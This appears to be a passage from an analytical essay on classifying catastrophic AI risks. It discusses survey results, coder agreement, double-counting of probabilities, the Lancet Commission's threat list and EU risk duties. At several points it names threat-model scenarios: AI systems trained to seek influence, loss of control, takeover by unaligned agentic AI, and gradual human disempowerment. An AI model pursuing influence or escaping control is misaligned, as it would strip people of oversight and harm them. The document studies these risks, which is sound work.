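- **Influence-seeking systems**: developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and people die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- **Easy-to-measure goals**: AI systems pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence.
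- **War**: developments in AI make a war between humans worse, and the war causes the catastrophe.
- **Misuse**: someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside a war of that kind.
- **Other scenarios**.

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five named scenarios, and 20 per cent for "other". Respondents disagreed widely despite these similar medians. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more, yet 64 per cent of respondents gave 10 per cent or less to at least three scenarios. Confidence in the answers was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

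The 20 per cent suggests that the list was incomplete, but it probably overstates how much was missing. Most of the respondents' extra scenarios had no public write-up, though at least a few were variations on the named ones. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also defined a catastrophe "due to AI" very broadly, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. As a reader pointed out, this includes a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if anyone had built it. Such a war fits none of the five scenarios, so it would count as "other". Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases but should have made this clear, and one respondent remembered being unsure about them.

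They also acknowledged problems with keeping the scenarios separate, even though the survey's wording excluded some overlaps, such as misuse within a war.

The survey predates today's AI systems by several generations, so it is now mainly of historical interest. Even then, 69 per cent of respondents said they had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since entering the field. No later survey of researchers appears to include the same question. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* rated the repository's 24 subdomains, but the highest harm level on their scale started at, for example, a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Their answers therefore don't show how they would divide existential risk.

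The nearest recent equivalent, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), surveyed 241 language models rather than people. It asked them for the most likely primary cause of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI. They had to choose from the four sources of risk described by Hendrycks and colleagues, with no "other" option. At their default settings the models chose rogue AI in 88 per cent of answers and an AI race in 10 per cent. They almost never chose malicious use, which had a median of at least 10 per cent in the 2020 survey.

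Part of this contrast comes from the form of the question. If every model assigned a probability of 40 per cent to rogue AI and 20 per cent to each of the other three causes, all of them would choose rogue AI, and the results would not show the 60 per cent assigned to the other causes. Kauk also thinks the models' answers probably reflect their training data, so the 241 models are not independent experts.

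### Whether coders choose the same category

To measure consistency, researchers have two or more coders classify the same cases separately. The percentage on which they agree can mislead, because coders who use one category most of the time will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

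A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders each put 90 of 100 scenarios under misalignment and 10 under misuse, and they agree on 90 of them. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Five studies of AI incidents report such figures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts failures in measuring AI systems into six classes. *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026) identifies the work tasks in each incident, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) tests whether incidents match a particular question, such as one about injuries from self-driving vehicles. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) classifies how people responded to incidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024)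 covers security incidents and uses the Jaccard index, which for two coders is the number of labels both chose divided by the number at least one chose.

| Study | Agreement between people | Agreement between an AI model and people |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluation Blindness* | κ = 1.00 | Not reported |
| *The Quiet Path* | κ = 0.89 | κ = 0.76, then 0.97 with a better prompt |
| *A pragmatic classification framework*, vehicle injuries | κ = 0.56 | κ = 0.69 |
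| *A pragmatic classification framework*, chatbots | κ = 0.68 | κ = 0.81 |
| *When AI Fails, What's Next?* | κ = 0.76 | κ = 0.84 and 0.88 |
| *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* | Jaccard 0.71 | Jaccard about 0.55 |

The perfect score is limited evidence of consistency because it comes from only 20 incidents. Coders who agreed 86 per cent of the time in the long run would still have about a 5 per cent chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. The paper also discloses that it cites a work by the second coder. Some of the cases were ambiguous too. When an AI system invented legal citations, the cause belonged in one class and the resulting legal liability in another. Both coders classified by consequence, but someone who classified by cause would have chosen differently. General typologies of catastrophe also differ on whether to classify by cause or consequence.

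The 0.97 is also inflated, because the researchers improved the prompt using the same 100 incidents they then tested it on. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, agreement between people was 0.76 overall but varied widely across the 32 subcategories, and was only 0.17 for protections against conflicts of interest.

In two of the studies, people agreed with a model more than with one another. This could happen if the model follows the most common reading of each category while each person departs from it in a different way. This agreement doesn't show that the model's labels are right, and *A pragmatic classification framework* warns that it compared too few pairs of coders to support a firm conclusion.

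None of these studies tested categories of existential risk, and no published study appears to have done so. Incidents are easier to classify in at least one respect, because they have already happened and been reported. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, advises keeping reported incidents separate from predicted risks. The repository has not been tested this way either. One person coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and Slattery and colleagues say that outside coders should check whether they get the same results.

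Two findings hint that a test might show the categories being applied inconsistently. Kauk asked each model the question five times at each setting, and in 28 per cent of the combinations of model and setting, the five answers were not consistent about the cause. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about whether the category "AI welfare and rights" was about harm to AI systems or harm to people.

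The AI takeover, pathogen and disempowerment scenarios would make good test cases. Coders would probably agree on whether everyone dies in each scenario, but agree less on whether disempowerment is a "flawed realisation", because that is a judgement about value. Disempowerment is also hard to classify in the repository, because coders must choose the single most relevant subdomain and it could fit under loss of human agency, concentration of power, the devaluation of human effort or competitive dynamics.

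### Counting one catastrophe twice

Overlap does little harm in a checklist such as Arda's twelve political risks. It matters when someone adds up probabilities, as in Bostrom's direct method of subtracting their sum from one. The correct rule for two risks is:

P(at least one) = P(A) + P(B) − P(both)

Suppose an analyst gives AI a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century and biology a 20 per cent chance. The sum is 30 per cent, but the correct total depends on how the two are related:

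| Relationship | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot both happen | 0% | 30% |
| They are independent | 2% | 28% |
| Half of the AI risk is an AI-made pathogen, also listed under biology | 5% | 25% |
| All of the AI risk is an AI-made pathogen, also listed under biology | 10% | 20% |

For independent risks, the error is two percentage points, because futures in which two separate disasters happen are counted twice. An AI-made pathogen is a single disaster that falls into two categories. If such pathogens make up half of the AI risk, adding the entries counts their 5 per cent twice, and the direct method puts humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe at 70 per cent instead of the correct 75 per cent.

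One way to avoid double-counting independent risks is to count only whichever catastrophe comes first. If AI and biological catastrophes are equally likely to come first in the futures where both would occur, their shares become 9 and 19 per cent, which correctly add up to 28. But each share then depends on the other risk. Eliminating the biological risk would raise AI's share to 10 per cent, though AI would be no more dangerous. This method also doesn't resolve the case of the AI-made pathogen, which would still be one event with two labels.

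The pathogen needs its own entry, which makes three: "AI without biology", "biology without AI" and "both". Covering every combination of the four sources of risk described by Hendrycks and colleagues would take 15 entries, and the repository's 24 subdomains would take more than 16 million (2²⁴ − 1). An analyst could instead give only the few largest overlaps their own entries, or use a rule like Critch and Tsimerman's, which assigns each mixed case to the earliest class that fits.

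Overlap between categories makes risk estimates hard to combine. The experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5 per cent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 per cent for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, if nobody took extra precautions. The paper acknowledges that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs in both categories. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes would be 42.5 per cent if the two never occurred together, 38 per cent if they were independent, and 21.5 per cent if every weapons catastrophe also counted as a capabilities catastrophe.

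Across the whole study, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. Those chances add up to at least 180 per cent, so their sum cannot be the chance of at least one catastrophe. Treating the 18 as independent 10 per cent risks would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but they are almost certainly not independent. Sienicki and Sienicki note that if important institutions rely on the same AI models or infrastructure, their failures may be correlated. The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and the paper warns readers not to infer from the separate figures that it is high.

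The same mistake can happen between lists. Replying to Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo wondered whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk instead of only AI. If not, AI might just have become involved in dangers that already existed. Adding the AI figures to older estimates for war, cyberattacks and disease would then count many of the same catastrophes twice.

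### What a catch-all class can do

A catch-all class deals with the opposite error, omitting a risk. If the listed risks exclude one another and add up to 20 per cent, the direct method gives an 80 per cent chance of success. Adding 5 per cent for unforeseen dangers lowers this to 75 per cent. Nobody can calculate the 5 per cent from past cases, but leaving it out amounts to an estimate of zero, which is harder to defend.

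The probability assigned to the catch-all category needs adjusting as knowledge improves. If researchers identify a new danger and estimate its probability at 2 per cent, the catch-all may already have included some or all of that 2 per cent. An analyst who adds the new entry and leaves the catch-all at 5 per cent could be counting it twice.

The wording of the class also affects whether the list is complete. Bostrom left supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts off his list of bangs, and his class "something unforeseen" does not cover them because people had foreseen them. Their small probabilities were therefore left out of the sum. A class called "all other causes" would have included them.

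"Other" has a different meaning in the repository's causal taxonomy. It covers risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting, risks that occur both before and after deployment, and risks described too vaguely to classify. The large "other" shares show that many risks don't fit a choice between two answers, or that their sources described them poorly. They don't measure unknown dangers, since all of these risks may have been foreseen.

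A mixed class like this can also make coders look more consistent than they are. If one coder chooses "other" because a description is vague and another chooses it because the harm has two causes, kappa still counts their choices as agreement. Asking coders to give a reason whenever they choose "other" would reveal the difference.

Examining the risks that do not fit a scheme can improve it. Slattery and colleagues began their domain taxonomy with an existing one for language models, then looked at the risks it left out. The most common were safety failures, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance, so they changed the categories to include them. This also showed that the original scheme had no suitable place for an AI takeover. Nobody can examine Bostrom's unforeseen dangers this way, but the scenarios that respondents wrote in under "other" in the 2020 survey could have supplied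 new categories for the next survey.

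## How the choice of scheme changes priorities

Gaps and overlaps in a classification matter most when an institution uses it to decide what to fund or test. Health ministries now have a ranked list of catastrophic threats to guide their spending, and AI developers have lists of risks to assess. Many slow or structural dangers are missing from both kinds of list.

### The Lancet Commission's 17 threats

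In 2022 the medical journal *The Lancet* set up a Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, which published its findings in October 2026. The commission examined hundreds of possible threats and chose 17 on which governments, funders and industry can realistically act, according to Europa Press' *Las 17 amenazas catastróficas que decidirán la salud humana antes de 2100* (2026).

The Commission compares threats in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to illness, disability or early death. The World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the Commission modelled plausible best and worst futures for each threat, up to 2100. The difference between them is the loss that good policy could avoid.

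Two threats are at the top of the Commission's "pyramid" because they could cause human extinction by 2100: malicious AI, and nuclear war followed by famine. The other 15 each pass a threshold of one billion DALYs, about as much as two Covid-19 pandemics. Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, lists them:

- **Diseases and personal health**: naturally occurring pandemics, antimicrobial resistance, obesity, high blood pressure, smoking, high alcohol use, poor mental health, childhood malnutrition and unhealthy ageing
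- **Social and environmental conditions**: air pollution, climate change, income inequality, low educational attainment, conventional war and the collapse of international health aid

Dockrill applies the figure of a billion years of healthy life to the avoidable loss, but Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, quotes the Commission's co-chair Natalia Kanem applying it to the whole loss expected in the "reference scenario". The two rules could produce different lists, since a disease might cause the loss of a billion years of healthy life even if policy could prevent little of that loss.

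For six of the threats, Europa Press gives these estimates of the avoidable loss:

| Threat | Avoidable loss by 2100, in billions of DALYs |
|---|---|
| Obesity | 23.1 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 |
| Malicious AI | 10.4 |
| Nuclear war | 9.35 |
| Climate change | 1.89 |

Malicious AI is at the top of the Commission's pyramid because the Commission put the potential for extinction first. If threats were ranked only by avoidable loss, it would come fourth, well behind obesity. A finance minister who used the table would therefore start with obesity rather than with AI and nuclear weapons, the priorities in the pyramid. The pyramid is closer than the table to Bostrom's view of what matters, because DALYs measure what people lose and leave out the generations who would never be born.

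The Commission left out asteroids and supervolcanoes because they are so unlikely to cause extinction before 2100. A rough calculation supports this. If extinction took an average of 40 years of healthy life from each of 9 billion people, the total loss would be 360 billion DALYs. An extinction risk would then need a probability of about 1 in 360 to reach an expected loss of one billion DALYs. Ord's ceiling for all natural risks together is about 1 in 2,000 per century, which gives an expected loss of less than 200 million DALYs.

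The Commission also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in existing living things. Dockrill reports that nobody has created such organisms yet and that the Commission thought it too early to quantify the danger. This is a weaker reason than the one for leaving out asteroids, which the Commission could show are improbable. It had no estimate for mirror life, and the dangers of new technologies are hardest to quantify when there is still time to prevent them. The Commission does propose a permanent monitor to track threats and update the list.

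The list leaves out some effects even of the threats it includes. The climate estimate compares about 1.8 °C of warming with 4.4 °C, but it counts only direct harms that researchers can measure today, such as those from extreme heat and air pollution. It omits displacement, drought and damage to mental health, so Europa Press says the true burden is probably higher.

### What "malicious" leaves out

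"Malicious AI" could mean a hostile machine or a criminal's tool. The World Health Summit's phrase, "the malicious use of artificial intelligence", fits only the second meaning. Neither phrase suggests well-meaning developers who give a system the wrong goals, or companies that replace their staff because their competitors have.

The Commission's text covers more than its label, "malicious AI", suggests. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes a passage about losing control to "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", whose subgoals might lead to "human disempowerment or elimination". A careful reader would therefore find the takeover scenario under that label. But a minister who saw only the pyramid might fund screening of synthetic DNA orders, which would hinder terrorists, and never think of testing AI systems for dangerous goals.

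A different name alone would not be enough to include gradual disempowerment, because people who lost their influence but stayed healthy would lose no DALYs. That limit is sensible for a health commission, but it becomes a problem if others treat the list as a general guide to catastrophe.

The label also leaves a gap in the coverage of biological threats. The only pandemics among the other 15 threats are "naturally occurring" ones. Going by the names, an engineered virus belongs under malicious AI if its makers used AI. It has no obvious place if they did not, or if it escaped from a laboratory by accident.

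### Forecasts from 2022

The Commission cites two estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100: 0.4 per cent from superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, and 3 per cent from AI specialists. Anderson traces both to a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute and describes them as estimates of "AI-driven" extinction, which would include a takeover by a misaligned system. Anyone who read them as the chance that a malicious person will use AI to kill everyone would overestimate that danger.

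AI's rank depends heavily on which of the two forecasts is used. If extinction means a loss of 360 billion DALYs, a 3 per cent chance gives an expected loss of 10.8 billion, while a 0.4 per cent chance gives 1.4 billion, less than the Commission's figure for climate change. This simple multiplication is not the Commission's model, but any model that uses these probabilities will be sensitive to the choice between them.

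The forecasts are also old. According to the EA Forum, 169 people took part in the tournament between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6 per cent. AI did reach that standard by 2025.

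The short-term results do not show that the specialists' 3 per cent is the better estimate of extinction. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views on long-term risk, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had been settled. Someone who misjudges how fast AI will improve may still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

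*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of a newer panel, conducted in May and June 2026, about AI catastrophes that kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. These figures do not replace the earlier estimate of 3 per cent, which was for extinction. Individual estimates for extinction can be far higher. Anderson quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

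The 2026 survey also shows how classification can affect an estimate. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without AI was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a smaller share treated the other dangers as substantial in their own right.

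Suppose two experts agree on a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, made up of 5 percentage points from AI alone, 5 from wars and pandemics that AI makes worse, and 5 from disasters without AI. The first expert counts the middle group as AI risk and puts AI's share of the total at two-thirds, while the second excludes it and gets one-third. A funder who divided money in proportion to risk would spend twice as much on AI risk on the first expert's advice, even though the experts disagree only about how to classify the middle group.

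### Risks that AI developers must assess

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by experts nominated by governments and international organisations, divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* describes systemic risks as broader harms to society from widespread deployment.

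The European Union uses "systemic risk" differently. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, completed in July 2025, applies to the providers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four specified risks. These compare with the review's eight as follows:

| Risk | Class in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | One of the EU code's four? |
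|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Yes, with nuclear and radiological ones |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Yes |
| Influence and manipulation | Malicious use | Yes |
| AI-generated content and crime | Malicious use | No |
| Loss of control | Malfunctions | Yes |
| Unreliable systems | Malfunctions | No |
| Labour market impacts | Systemic | No |
| Risks to human autonomy | Systemic | No |

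The EU always requires providers to assess four "systemic risks", but none of them is systemic in the review's sense. The two risks closest to gradual disempowerment, lost jobs and lost autonomy, are not among the four. The code's "loss of control" does not obviously cover them, since a society might still be able to shut down its AI models but be too dependent on them to do so.

ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the code also requires providers to look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights and to society's well-being, and gives harm to democratic processes as an example. But providers decide which of these risks their own models pose. Naming a risk creates more work for them, so they have little reason to search hard for slow ones.

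Companies' frameworks have similar limits. One developer's framework, posted by METR (2025), uses the same four categories and provides for identifying others. It covers risks from the company's models that could "reasonably foreseeably cause large-scale harm". Gradual disempowerment fits this definition poorly because it could happen without any single company's models causing large-scale harm.

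The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set stricter conditions. OpenAI tracked a capability most closely only if the risk it posed was plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Gradual disempowerment is hard to measure, and by the time it was clearly impossible to remedy, it would be too late to prevent.

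The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives slow risks more attention. Systemic risks take up about 12 of its 51 pages on particular risks, and human autonomy gets almost as many pages as loss of control. But according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, the report examines risks linked to the most capable systems, whereas Kasirzadeh's accumulative risks could come partly from quite ordinary systems, such as facial recognition cameras.

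*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) gives a more direct reason for ranking slow risks lower. It rates several kinds of AI risk by evidence and severity, and says structural risks cause "limited current harm" that accumulates over time. It calls catastrophic risks severe because of their "potential consequences", while conceding that real-world exposure to them is limited. It therefore stresses present harm for structural risks but possible harm for catastrophic ones. Structural risks could look much worse if they were also judged by what they might eventually do.

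### The case for short lists

There are good reasons to keep the list of compulsory risks short. A tester can give one group of novices an AI model and another only a search engine, ask both to plan how to produce a pathogen, and compare the plans. Another tester can let a model operate on a simulated computer network. A bad result on either test can stop or delay a release. No comparable test of a single model would show whether people will still have influence in 2060.

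Enforcement depends on such results. CSET describes a cycle in which a provider estimates how likely and severe a risk is, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) treats model evaluations as integral throughout this process. If a company declared its effect on human autonomy acceptable, a regulator would have little basis to disagree. A duty that nobody can check could make things worse by producing reassuring paperwork.

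Short lists also concentrate effort. A company with 24 evaluators could assign six to each of four risks, but only one to each of the repository's 24 subdomains. A developer acting alone has limited power over structural risks anyway, whereas a government could change the taxes that make replacing workers attractive.

These arguments justify leaving slow risks out of a developer's compulsory tests, but they don't justify having nobody plan for them. In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the chairs who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter call it a voluntary tool for meeting one subset of the law's obligations. It would be a mistake to treat its four risks as a complete account of what could go wrong, and so give no ministry the job of monitoring the rest.

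### Cause or record

These lists may have little effect and only record what people already worried about. The history of the Lancet Commission supports this view. IHME's *Tackling the global health threats of the future* (2022), which announced the Commission, named pandemics, climate change, conflict, ageing populations, obesity and antimicrobial resistance. It did not name AI, but left room for other threats that might emerge. AI then advanced rapidly, and four years later it was at the top of the pyramid.

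Once a list exists, though, people use it as an argument. A separate Lancet commission on misinformation begins its text, which appears in HIFA's *The Lancet Commission on rethinking misinformation, health, and human security* (2026), by noting that the United Nations and the World Economic Forum have ranked misinformation among the top global risks. The commission might have existed without those rankings, but its members evidently expected them to persuade readers.

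Lists can also shape the evidence behind later lists. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* notes that the evidence on catastrophic AI risks comes mainly from capability evaluations and expert assessments. Companies run many of these evaluations because the risks are already on their lists. The results then give officials a reason to keep those risks listed, while risks that nobody has to test for produce no results. Incident databases have a similar bias, because a gradual loss of influence may never produce a reportable event.

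The choice of scheme probably affects priorities most where a category comes with a duty. A health minister can ignore the Commission's pyramid, but a company that has signed the EU code has to assess all four named risks. The companies might have tested for most of those risks anyway, in which case the code mostly recorded existing practice.

To isolate the effect of the name, researchers could give funders identical descriptions of the AI threat, titled "malicious AI" for half of them and "AI" for the rest, and ask them all to divide an imaginary budget between preventing misuse and controlling AI systems. If the two groups divided it similarly, the Commission's choice of name would matter little. However, because the money is imaginary, their choices might not predict real spending.

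Spending records would be better evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies raise their yearly spending on a risk from 2 million to 10 million euros after the EU adds it to its compulsory list, while their yearly spending on a similar unlisted risk rises from 2 million to 4 million. Growing concern about AI in general might explain 2 million of the 8 million increase, and the listing might explain the other 6 million.

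Even that could overstate the list's effect, because officials may have listed the risk when new evidence was making companies worry about it anyway. The best test would be a risk that got onto the list, or just missed it, for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a last-minute compromise between negotiators. If spending then followed the list, the listing would be the likely cause.
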